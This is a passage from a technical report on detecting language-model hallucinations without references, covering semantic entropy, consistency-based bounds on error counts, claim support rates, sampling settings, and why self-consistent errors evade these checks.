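Counting different answers requires deciding which answers are different. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" are three strings with one meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed grouping answers by meaning before measuring how widely they are spread. The procedure has three steps:

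1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, given the question.
3. Compute the entropy of the clusters.

The question matters in the second step because "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only when it is read as an answer to "What is the capital of France?"

Entropy is a quantity from information theory that measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If $p(c)$ is the share of answers in cluster $c$, the semantic entropy is

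$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log_2 p(c)$$

Suppose a model answers the question "In what year was William T. Freeman born?" ten times, with these invented results:

| Year | Answers | Share | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 1960 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.521 |
| 1957 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.464 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.485 |

The semantic entropy is 1.49 bits. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 3.32 if all ten differed. Without clustering, ten differently worded sentences would score 3.32 even if they all said 1955. The unit depends on the base of the logarithm. Li, Dai and Li (2026) use base 2 in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, while Kuhn and colleagues use the natural logarithm, which would give 1.03 instead of 1.49. A checker who copies a threshold from a paper needs to know which logarithm the paper uses.

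Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, an open model from 2022, with ten answers per question. On TriviaQA, the model gave 3.9 distinct answers on average when it was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83, and counting the distinct answers reached 0.79, so most of the signal comes from the number of different answers. The gap was larger on CoQA, where the model reads a passage before answering, with 0.77 for semantic entropy and 0.66 for counting.

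Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) extended the test to six models and five question sets in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*). They call a claim a "confabulation" if it is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it can change with the random choice of words. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 over the 30 combinations of model and question set. Entropy computed without clustering averaged 0.69, as did a classifier trained on the model's internal states. Showing the model its sampled answers and asking whether the main one was true averaged 0.70. These scores count every wrong answer as an error to detect, including those the model repeats every time, which semantic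 entropy can't detect.

The measure also works without token probabilities, so it can be used with commercial models that return only text. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting the answers in each cluster, as in the example above, did about as well as adding up the probabilities the model had assigned to them.

### Results on newer models

Li and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 for semantic entropy on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, before any special training. Chauhan compared six consistency scores in 2026, with five samples per question at temperature 1. The table gives the AUROC of the best score in each case. These figures are somewhat inflated because the best score was chosen using the same data.

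| Question set | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| PopQA | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| HaluEval | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| SelfAware (unanswerable questions) | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On TriviaQA, the two larger models are much harder to check than the small one. Chauhan links this to a growing share of wrong answers that the model repeats in every sample. PopQA shows the opposite pattern, so model size alone does not predict how well resampling will work. On questions with no answer, the best score for the larger models was no better than guessing.

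Semantic entropy was the best of the six scores in only one of the twelve cases, while the average probability that two answers do not contradict each other was best in four. On long texts, by contrast, a score that penalised only contradictions did worst in the tests by Bouchard and colleagues. This is probably because every short answer addresses the question, so the absence of a contradiction is evidence of agreement. A long answer can avoid contradicting a claim by leaving out the subject.

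Cherif ran a small test in 2026 on 600 responses by four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Semantic entropy tended to be higher for correct responses than for false ones, the reverse of what is expected, while agreement between claims reached an AUROC of 0.64. The highest error rate among the test's three domains was 37 times the lowest. This may partly explain the result, because a pooled AUROC mixes differences between domains with differences within them. Even so, anyone using such a score on a new model should first test it on questions with known answers.

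### What disagreement guarantees

Semantic entropy only ranks answers by suspicion, but the clusters also prove something. Suppose that a question has exactly one right answer and that no two clusters can both be right. At most one cluster is then correct, so every answer outside it is wrong. Whichever cluster that is, it cannot be bigger than the largest. If $N$ is the number of answers and $n_{\max}$ the size of the largest cluster, then

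$$\text{wrong answers} \ge N - n_{\max}$$

In the Freeman example, at least 10 − 5 = 5 answers are wrong. Freeman was born in 1957, the year given by the smallest cluster, so eight are actually wrong. The formula gives the size of the smallest cover of the contradiction graph, because any two answers from different clusters contradict each other.

The same reasoning applies to the model's behaviour in general. Let $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ be the probabilities with which it gives each possible answer. Its error rate is 1 minus the probability of the right answer, so

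$$P(\text{wrong}) = 1 - p_{\text{right}} \ge 1 - \max_i p_i$$

If the model never gives the right answer, $p_{\text{right}}$ is 0 and the model is always wrong. A checker has to estimate the largest probability from the samples, and small samples tend to overstate it, which makes the bound too low on average. For example, a model that picks a birthday at random from 365 dates is wrong 99.7% of the time. Ten samples from it will usually all differ, in which case the estimated largest probability is 1/10 and the estimated bound is 90%.

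If all ten answers agree, the first formula gives 10 − 10 = 0 and the second gives 1 − 1 = 0. The answers could all be right or all be wrong, but agreement is still useful evidence because it often goes with correctness. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) states this common assumption mathematically in three ways and reports support for it on eight datasets covering question answering, summaries and database queries.

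The bound is often far below the true number of errors. Li and colleagues illustrate semantic entropy with a model that, when asked for the capital of Canada, answers Toronto twice, Montreal once and Vancouver once. The disagreement shows that at least two answers are wrong, but all four are, since the capital is Ottawa.

Entropy and the bound can also rank questions differently. If ten answers split into two clusters of five, the entropy is 1 bit and at least five answers must be wrong. If they split into one cluster of six and four single answers, the entropy is higher, at 1.77 bits, but the bound is only four errors.

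The bound covers the sampled answers, but the answer given to the user may be generated with different settings. In the example from the start of this report, a model whose most likely answer is 1955 gives that year with a probability of 67% at temperature 1, so its error rate is at least 33%. At temperature 0.5 the minimum error rate falls to 13%, and with greedy decoding it falls to zero because the answer is always the same. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 but judged an answer generated at 0.1, so disagreement among their samples is a reason to doubt the judged answer but doesn't set a minimum on its chance of being wrong.

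The proof also fails if two clusters can both be right. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It answered "1998" in one of the samples they print and "1 October 1998" in two others. The full date entails the year, but not the reverse, so their program put the answers in separate clusters and wrongly flagged the question. For these three samples, the formula would give at least one error, though the answers don't conflict. A checker has to merge compatible clusters before using the bound.

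The bound should exclude refusals. If six answers are "1955" and four are "I don't know", the entropy is 0.97 bits, even though the six answers that give a year agree. The bound computed on those six alone is zero.

### A biography, one claim at a time

Two biographies of the same person almost never entail each other, so clustering whole biographies would put each in its own cluster and give the maximum entropy every time. Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't help much, because the model may write about family in one sample and work in the next. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turned each claim into questions:

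1. A language model splits the biography into claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim could answer, without giving away the facts in it.
3. The model that wrote the biography answers each question three times, as briefly as possible. The prompt includes the biography up to that point.
4. A program clusters the three answers together with the original claim and computes the entropy.
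5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

Suppose the claim is that Helen Marsh, the invented botanist, was born in 1921. The model answers the question "When was Helen Marsh born?" three times, giving 1921, 1923 and 1923. With the original claim, these answers form two clusters of two, which have an entropy of 1 bit out of a possible 2. But some of the six questions may not ask about the year, for example by asking what happened to her in Perth. If only two questions are about the year and both score 1 bit, while the other four score 0, the average is 0.33 and the claim looks fairly safe. Farquhar and colleagues name badly aimed questions as the main source of errors in the procedure.

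They tested the method on biographies that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote about 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of which were false. The method ranked claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was likely to be true, and better than showing GPT-4 the regenerated answers and asking it ten times whether the original was true. But when a user discards more than the most suspect 20% of claims, the remaining claims are slightly more accurate with the second of these baselines.

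Forty-five false claims from one model are weak evidence, and in the later comparison by Bouchard and colleagues, question-based scoring did clearly worse than comparing each claim with whole sampled answers. Question-based scoring also takes a lot of computation, since six questions with three answers each make 18 answers per claim, or about 130 for a biography with seven claims.

### Support rates and graphs

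A simpler score for a claim is its support rate, the share of sampled answers that entail it. Bouchard and colleagues use the average probability of entailment instead of a yes-or-no count:

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_e(y_j, s)$$

Here $s$ is the claim, $y_1$ to $y_m$ are the sampled answers, and $p_e(y_j, s)$ is the probability, according to a detector, that answer $y_j$ entails the claim. Suppose ten further biographies of Marsh treat three claims like this:

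| Claim in the delivered text | Support | Contradict | Don't mention | Support rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh was born in 1921 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 40% |
| Marsh became director in 1960 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 90% |
| Marsh wrote a book on mosses | 3 | 0 | 7 | 30% |

The book has the lowest support rate, which is a reason to look it up early, but the bound doesn't apply to it because no sample contradicts it. The bound applies to the birth year, though. If all five contradicting samples say 1923, then five of the ten texts, including the delivered one, say 1921 and the other five say 1923, so at least five are wrong.

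Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, point out that the support rate is the simplest of a larger family of measures. They split the sampled answers into claims, merge claims that mean the same thing, and draw a graph with one point for each answer and one for each claim. A line joins each claim to every answer that entails it. The support rate is the number of lines at a claim (its degree) divided by the number of answers.

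Other measures use more of the graph. Closeness, for example, is the inverse of a claim's average distance from all the other points. A claim is one step from the answers that contain it, two steps from the other claims in those answers, and three or more from everything else. Two claims that each appear in three of ten answers have the same support rate, but if one appears in answers full of widely shared claims and the other in unusual answers, the first has higher closeness and so looks more credible.

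For models such as GPT-4, closeness improved the area under the precision-recall curve by an average of 6.8% over existing scores. This is a relative gain, so a score of 0.70 would rise to about 0.75. Bouchard and colleagues later tested closeness and four other graph measures and found that the plain average probability of entailment did as well or better. One possible reason is that closeness helps by separating tied claims, which are common because a yes-or-no count over ten answers can take only eleven values. Averaged probabilities also separate these claims, without a graph. Since the graph also requires splitting and merging the claims of every sample, the average is the better starting point. In the same comparison, scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences.

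Claim scores can also be used to rewrite an answer. Jiang and colleagues collect the claims from all the samples, discard those with low scores, and have a language model write a new text from the rest. This raised the share of true claims by 2 to 4% over existing methods. When they set the threshold so that 95% of the remaining claims were true, the texts contained 70% more true claims than the baselines' texts. Bouchard and colleagues also found such filtering highly effective. The same method is less able to catch the remaining errors, because any false claim that survives is one the model tends to repeat.

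### Choosing the settings

The studies differ in how many answers they sample and how.

| Source | Further answers | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Manakul and colleagues | 20 | 1 |
| Kuhn and colleagues | 10 | 0.5 worked best |
| Farquhar and colleagues | 10 (3 per question for biographies) | 1 |
| Chauhan | 5 | 1 |
| Cherif | 5 | 0.7 |
| Li and colleagues | 9 | 0.8 |

Additional samples help less and less. With ChatGPT as the detector, SelfCheckGPT's correlation with human labels for passages was 0.76 with four samples and 0.78 with 20. The next table shows why by giving the chance that every further answer agrees with the delivered one, which leaves no disagreement to detect.

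| Chance that the model repeats the delivered answer | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Sampling five answers almost always reveals when a model is guessing between two options, but no practical number of samples reveals an error that the model repeats 99 times in 100. Going from five to 20 samples therefore mainly helps detect wrong answers that the model gives most of the time but not nearly every time.

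Temperature involves a similar trade-off. Raising it makes answers more varied, so wrong answers conflict more often, but the model also makes mistakes on questions it would otherwise get right. On TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues got the best AUROC at an intermediate temperature of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues found that their results did not depend much on the sampling settings. They sampled at a temperature of 1 but excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which probably limited the extra mistakes.

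The program that decides whether two answers mean the same thing can also introduce errors. Kuhn and colleagues checked theirs by hand on 300 generated answers and found it right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Even at this accuracy, errors add up over many comparisons. If ten answers all mean the same thing, and the program compares each of the other nine with the first and wrongly separates them 5% of the time, independently, there is a 37% chance of at least one error. A single wrongly separated answer gives an entropy of 0.47 bits, so a checker who flagged every entropy above zero would flag more than a third of such questions.

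A looser test can instead group contradictory answers together. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues treated two answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. That solves the problem of the BSkyB date. But the standard clustering procedure compares each new answer only with the first one in a cluster. If the first is "born in 1955", both "born on 15 August 1955" and "born on 3 March 1955" could join it, and the conflict between the two dates would be missed.

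The model that does the checking also has to be capable enough. GPT-3 could check its own passages with SelfCheckGPT's prompt, and ChatGPT did slightly better, but a smaller GPT-3 model and the original LLaMA could not perform the check.

A checker also has to choose the entropy above which to flag an answer. With ten answers, the three lowest entropies above zero are 0.47 (nine answers against one), 0.72 (eight against two) and 0.88 (seven against three). A threshold of 0.6 would tolerate one stray answer, but it would also pass a model that consistently gives a different answer one time in ten. Chauhan picks the threshold that best separates right from wrong among 500 answers with known truth. A user without a reference has no such set for the text at hand, and a threshold tuned on another model or at another temperature may not fit. Alansari and Luqman list this sensitivity as a main weakness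 of uncertainty scores. A checker can avoid choosing a threshold by ranking the claims by entropy and looking up as many of the most suspect ones as time allows.

Some false alarms will remain whatever settings are used, because correct answers vary too. "Name a city on the Danube" has many right answers, and descriptions of someone's career can stress different posts each time. Narrower questions help. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues asked for "only a name, place, or thing", which removes much of the variation in wording and detail. But a narrow question can still have two right answers, so a person should read the clusters before treating disagreement as proof of hallucination.

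### Beside the check within one text

A checker with access to the model can first search the text for contradictions, which takes less compute, and then sample more answers to check the claims that the text states only once.

| | Contradictions within the delivered text | Disagreement across sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| What a hit proves | At least one of the conflicting claims is false, if the conflict is real | At least N minus the largest cluster are wrong, if the question has one right answer and the clusters exclude each other. A low support rate alone proves nothing |
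| Where the error lies | In the text the user received, though the checker may not know which claim to remove | Somewhere among the answers. The delivered one may be right |
| What the checker needs | Only the text | The prompt and access to the model that wrote the text |
| Cost | No further answers. The Marsh biography with 18 claims took 29 comparisons and a timeline | For a long answer with 25 claims, ten further answers and about 250 comparisons. The question-based method takes 18 short answers per claim |
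| What it misses | False claims that nothing else in the text conflicts with, including most facts stated once | False claims that the model repeats in every sample |
| Common false alarms | Claims about different people, times or senses that look like one | Several right answers, different levels of detail, and details that other answers leave out |

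## What share of hallucinations these checks catch

A check that resamples the model and looks for disagreement has a good chance of flagging a wrong answer that changes in at least one sample (an inconsistent error), but almost no chance of flagging one that comes back every time (a self-consistent error). The share of hallucinations it catches therefore depends on how many of each the model produces.

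### Recall as a weighted sum

Let $s$ be the share of a model's errors that are self-consistent, $r_s$ the share of those that the check flags, and $r_v$ the share of inconsistent errors that it flags. Then

$$\text{recall} = s\,r_s + (1-s)\,r_v$$

Suppose people have found 200 wrong answers from a model. The model repeats 60 of them in every sample, so a self-contradiction check misses those. If the check flags 80% of the other 140, it catches 112 of the 200, a recall of 56%. Flagging all 140 would raise recall to 70%.

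In practice $r_s$ is a little above zero, because a detector sometimes wrongly counts two wordings of one answer as two answers. If this happens with 10% of unanimous answers, the check also flags six of the 60 repeated errors, and recall rises to 59%. But the detector flags right answers at the same rate, so looking up a random 10% of the unanimous answers would find as many errors.

Most of the errors the check misses are self-consistent. Suppose the 200 errors were among 1,000 answers, and the check also flags 80 of the 800 correct ones. A user who sets aside the 192 flagged answers keeps 808, of which 88 are wrong. The error rate drops from 20% to 11%, but the self-consistent share of errors rises from 30% to 68% (60 of 88). More resampling could catch at most the other 28.

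### How the settings change the split

Whether an error counts as self-consistent depends on how many samples the checker draws, so two studies can classify the same error differently. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.95, the chance that every sample repeats it is 77% with 5 samples, 60% with 10 and 46% with 15.

Temperature matters as much. In the example at the start of this report, a model gives 1955 as a year of birth with probability 67% at temperature 1 and 87% at temperature 0.5. If 1955 is wrong, 15 samples will all repeat it 0.2% of the time at temperature 1 and 12% at temperature 0.5.

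The program that decides whether two answers mean the same thing also affects the share of errors counted as self-consistent, because its mistakes add up across comparisons. If it compares all 120 pairs among 16 answers and has an independent 1% chance of wrongly separating each equivalent pair, it will count an error repeated in all 16 answers as unanimous only 30% of the time. Real programs do better on short answers, which often match word for word. A published share of self-consistent errors is hard to interpret without all three settings.

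### Measuring the share on one's own text

Anyone who plans to rely on a check can measure its recall on a labelled sample:

1. Collect claims at random from the kind of text the check will cover, written by the same model with the same settings.
2. Look up every claim in trusted sources and keep the false ones.
3. Run the check on the false claims exactly as it will run later.
4. Count how many the check flags, and how many the model repeats in every sample. Dividing each count by the number of false claims gives the recall and $s$.

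This scheme suits short answers better than biographies, because additional sampled biographies may leave out a false claim rather than contradict it. Such claims are best counted separately.

Estimating recall precisely takes a fair number of errors. At 95% confidence, a measured recall of 56% has a margin of about 7 percentage points either way with 200 errors, and about 18 with 30 errors. If a fifth of the claims are false, finding 200 errors means looking up 1,000 claims. Looking up all the flagged claims but only a random sample of the others takes fewer lookups. In the example above, that could mean the 192 flagged answers and a random 200 of the 808 unflagged ones. If 22 of those 200 are wrong, about 89 of the 808 are. Adding the 112 errors among the flagged answers gives a recall of 112/201, or 56%, from 392 lookups. The range is wider, though, at roughly 47% to 67%. Looking up only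 the flagged claims would give the precision but not the recall.

Labelling mistakes distort $s$ in one direction. If the reference is wrong or too strict, a right answer gets the label "error", and the model will probably repeat it in every sample because it is right, so it counts as a self-consistent error. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran into a similar problem when counting software packages that language models had invented. Earlier versions of the study listed 127 invented names that all five tested models had produced. But 26 of them came from correct code in which a module and the package containing it have different names, and a new check against the live package registries left 104. A checker should therefore look up the repeated errors again, in a second source if possible, before trusting a high share of self-consistent errors.

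### How detectors do on each kind of error

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the two kinds of error separately. They took a model's answer at temperature 0 and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong first answer self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, judged by whether they entailed each other. They tested detectors on answers to science questions (SciQ) and trivia questions (TriviaQA) from four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the eight combinations of model and question set.

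| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe combined with a second model's | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings, is the best at detecting inconsistent errors and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. Most of its AUROCs on self-consistent errors are below 0.5 because these errors have an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. Such errors can at best tie with right answers that are also unanimous, and a tie counts half. If 92% of right answers are unanimous, the AUROC is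 0.46, which is the average of the eight results. Two of the eight exceed 0.5, probably because the program that compares meanings sometimes treats answers with the same meaning as different.

The probes in the last two rows are small classifiers that read a model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. They do much better, but they must be trained on answers already known to be true or false. The cross-model version gives the finished answer to a second model, trains another probe on that model's hidden states, and takes a weighted average of the two scores. Tan and colleagues tried this because different models seldom share their self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. That figure covers one pair of models from different companies, and the Llama model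 is five times larger, so it may have learned more of the right answers.

Even a second model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on the science questions from 0.825 to between 0.836 and 0.845, depending on the small model used. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the AUROC reached 0.869, and the best weighting gave no weight to the original model's probe.

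### What happens as models grow

Tan and colleagues also counted errors for nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made markedly fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

When a larger share of a model's errors are self-consistent, any check that relies on disagreement has lower recall, even if the text is more accurate. For example, a small model might make 300 errors on a set of questions, 60 of them self-consistent, and a large model 120 errors, also with 60 self-consistent. If the check flags 80% of each model's inconsistent errors, its recall is 64% for the small model and 40% for the large one. Fewer errors get through with the large model, 72 instead of 108, but finding no contradictions adds less confidence than it does for the small model.

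The drop in Chauhan's best consistency score on TriviaQA, from 0.81 for Llama 3 8B to about 0.65 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, fits this pattern. The small model got 41% of answers wrong, and the larger two got between 17% and 20% wrong. Like recall, AUROC is a weighted sum over the two kinds of error, so we can use it to estimate $s$ roughly. A detector with an AUROC of $A_s$ on self-consistent errors and $A_v$ on the rest scores $s A_s + (1-s) A_v$ overall, where $s$ is the probability that a randomly chosen error is self-consistent. Tan and colleagues' averages for semantic entropy were 0.46 and 0.88. In Chauhan's tests, semantic entropy scored 0.79 for Llama 3 8B, 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If Tan's averages carried over, about a fifth of the small model's errors would be self-consistent, and about three-fifths of the larger models'. They may not carry over exactly,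 since Chauhan used other models and drew five samples at temperature 1.

The trend did not hold on PopQA, where the two larger models were easier to check than the small one. Many PopQA questions are about obscure people and works, and a large model may guess a different answer each time.

A more consistent model can also be less accurate than others of similar ability. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models applied the same concept across related prompts. The more consistent models were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after adjusting for benchmark performance. The model that contradicts itself least may therefore make mistakes that are harder to find with these checks.

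### Four cells and a worked count

Chauhan's DECK scheme sorts errors into four cells, named Drift, Entrenched, Confabulation and Knotted, using two signals: the consistency of the model's output and the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. One of Chauhan's worked examples gives enough figures to calculate how many of the 205 wrong answers that Llama 3 8B gave to 500 TriviaQA questions fall into each cell.

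| | Answers vary between samples | Answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Drift: 23 errors | Entrenched: 35 errors |
| Low token probability | Confabulation: 119 errors | Knotted: 28 errors |

Here "agree" means that the consistency score is above a threshold, so some errors in the right-hand column are not unanimous. The consistency score flags the 142 errors in the left-hand column, out of 205 in total, which is a recall of 69%. It also flags 58 of the 295 right answers, so its precision is 71%. Also flagging answers with low token probability adds the Knotted errors, which raises recall to 83% and lowers precision to about 65%. These figures are slightly inflated because Chauhan set the thresholds on the same 500 questions.

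Neither signal catches the 35 Entrenched errors, 17% of the total, because the model gives the same wrong answer each time with high probability. Chauhan argues that only a judge model trained by someone else can find them.

Chauhan tested the scheme by predicting which cell the answers to particular kinds of question would fall in. Answers about popular subjects were predicted to fall mostly in the Entrenched cell, and 53% to 87% did. This is weak support because the test included correct answers, and a correct answer that the model repeats with high probability lands in the same cell. Questions about rare subjects are more informative. Confabulation was the most common cell, as predicted, with 38% to 50% of answers, but about 30% of GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers were Entrenched.

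### The topic changes the mix

The same model's errors can mostly repeat on one subject and mostly vary on another. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 open models multiple-choice questions several times, changing only the order of the options or examples or the wording of the prompt, and counted the questions on which a model's choice changed. This differs from resampling, but it also separates stable errors from unstable ones.

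GPT-NeoX 20B, an open model from 2022, chose the right answer 20% of the time on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Its choice changed on 23% of the questions and stayed the same on the other 77%. At most 20 of those 77 percentage points can be right answers, so it repeated the same wrong choice on at least 57% of the questions, which is at least 71% of its errors. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, it was right 29% of the time, but its choice changed on 52% of the questions. The same reasoning puts the repeated share of its errors there between 26% and 67%. The model's accuracy is similar on the two sets, but a check based on disagreement would miss a larger share of its errors on TruthfulQA.

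Ganesh and colleagues also examined four uncertainty scores, including one based on SelfCheckGPT, on three question sets. Average scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of score and question set, but between right and wrong answers in only six, none of them on TruthfulQA. The researchers acknowledge that comparing averages across 16 models is a crude test. A score may still rank individual answers usefully, but the pattern fits what the scores measure, which is uncertainty rather than correctness.

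Hallucinations are even harder to catch when a question has no answer. Chauhan gave three models 500 unanswerable questions from SelfAware and counted a response as right only if it contained a phrase such as "I don't know" or "it's unclear". By this rule, the models made up an answer 88% to 93% of the time. Consistency failed to detect these answers, and so did other signals. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 scores Chauhan tried, including token probabilities and some judge models, had an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than chance. Asking GPT-4o whether its own answer was true had an AUROC of 0.68 on TriviaQA but 0.33 on these questions, so this method tended to give higher scores to made-up answers than to admissions of ignorance.

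These results are rough because only 36 to 60 responses per model counted as right, and the phrase list would miss doubt expressed in other words. Chauhan's advice to filter out unanswerable questions before any scoring is still sensible, and a person checking text can do the same by asking whether anyone could know if the claim is true.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found in *HACK* that a model can repeat an error even when it has learned the right answer. They asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each question six times, once at temperature 0 and five times at 0.5, and selected the questions that a model answered correctly every time. Then they asked those questions again with an ordinary change to the prompt, such as an instruction to be accurate or a hesitant, chatty introduction. The models then got 3%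 to 14% of them wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had given Greenland's national animal as the polar bear, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt told it to be truthful and meticulous.

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the first token, by the gap between the two most likely tokens, and by semantic entropy. For each measure they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the wrong answers fell on the certain side of the threshold, and the share varied by measure. For Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, about 40% of wrong answers looked certain by the token-based measures and 20% by semantic entropy. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found a similar range, 10% to 40%, with two other prompts.

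To test whether the models had learned the answers, the researchers shifted the models' hidden states in a direction associated with correct output. This fixed 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the models could answer, but only 5% to 7% on questions they had never answered correctly.

Errors like these are a small part of the total. Llama 3.1 8B answered 66% of the TriviaQA questions correctly all six times, then got about 5% of those wrong under everyday prompts, or about 3% of all questions. It failed all six times on 31%. So about a tenth of its errors were on questions it could answer, and even at the top of the range, the confident ones would be about 4% of its errors.

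Errors made with certainty are also easier to catch than other repeated errors. Resampling with the same prompt will often return the same wrong answer, but rewording the prompt may bring back the right one. These errors recurred across prompts more than chance would predict. On Natural Questions, the overlap between the sets from two prompts (shared errors divided by all errors in either set) was 13% to 41%, against 4% to 14% for randomly chosen errors. But most of them appeared under only one of the two prompts, so a checker with only a few extra queries should use some of them on a reworded question.

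The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 was as certain of its wrong answers as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so. Training a model to follow instructions made first-token probability less useful for catching errors. About 20% of the original Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, and in the instruction-trained version about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

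### Errors that follow other errors

Figures from short questions may overstate what a check finds in a long text, because once a model has written a false claim, later claims tend to agree with it. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims directly after it, using long answers by four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, which made them harder to detect. These later claims made up about four-fifths of the errors (10,900, against 2,858 first claims).

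Errors were more strongly linked in the larger models. A false claim was 1.08 times as likely after another false claim as after a true one for the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely for the 8-billion-parameter model. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, which overstates his results. On one set of factual questions, the share of false claims rose by 14% between the start and the end of an answer for the smallest Qwen3 model, from 63% to about 72%. For the largest, with 32 billion parameters, it rose by 153%, from 11% to about 28%. The largest model still made far fewer errors at every point, though more of them came late in the answer.

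Asking about a late claim in a fresh prompt, as Gupta and colleagues do, partly avoids this effect.

### Where repeated errors come from

Common misconceptions are the most obvious source of errors that repeat across samples. If many web pages repeat a myth, a model trained on them will assign it a high probability, and every sample will probably contain it. The stable errors on TruthfulQA support this, since its questions target such myths. Ganesh and colleagues also name outdated information, flawed sources and bias in the training data. In these cases the model has learned something definite but wrong, rather than lacking knowledge.

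A model that doesn't know the answer can also answer consistently if the question suggests a default. PopQA builds its questions from templates such as "What is X's occupation?". Chauhan found that when the model had seen little about a person, it sometimes gave the most common answer for that template, such as "politician", in every sample. A false birth date is more likely to vary, because no date is an obvious default. Agreement between samples is therefore weaker evidence that a claim is true when the claim is typical of its kind.

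Models also share gaps in knowledge because they learn from much the same public text, so a judge model may know no more than the one it judges. Tan and colleagues suggest that repeated errors come from misconceptions in the training data or biases from later supervised training, but they did not test either explanation. The 9.6% overlap they report seems inconsistent with misconceptions being the main cause, because a popular myth should mislead most models. Many repeated errors may instead be particular to one model, or the larger model may have learned the correct answers. Training that rewards agreement between a model's own samples could also add to the repeated errors.

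The measurements of self-consistent errors above all come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so the share of errors that are self-consistent in 2026 models is uncertain. The nearest evidence is Churilov's study of invented software packages, which gave nearly 40,000 programming questions to each of five models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the best commercial models of 2024. Each model answered each question only once, so the study didn't measure how often a model would repeat an invented name. But all five models invented 104 of the same names, which cannot be accidents of one model's sampling. For those names, asking a second model could produce agreement instead of a warning.

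## Checking against outside sources or a second model

Outside evidence should replace a reference-free check when a model's answers could agree and still be wrong, as with common misconceptions, questions with an obvious default answer, and facts that have changed since the model's training. A source is also necessary when the user needs the right answer, because resampling can show that a model is unsure when Freeman was born, but only a source can establish that it was in 1957. If a mistake would be serious, as with a drug dose, the claim needs a source however often the model repeats it.

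### Split, search, judge, score

Retrieval-grounded verification checks claims against documents that a search finds. Most programs that do this follow the four steps that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, automated for biographies:

1. A language model splits the text into atomic claims.
2. For each claim, a search program picks five passages from the subject's Wikipedia page.
3. A judge, usually another language model, reads the passages and the claim and answers "True" or "False".
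4. The score is the share of claims that the judge finds supported.

For an answer $y$ with the claims $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, the score is

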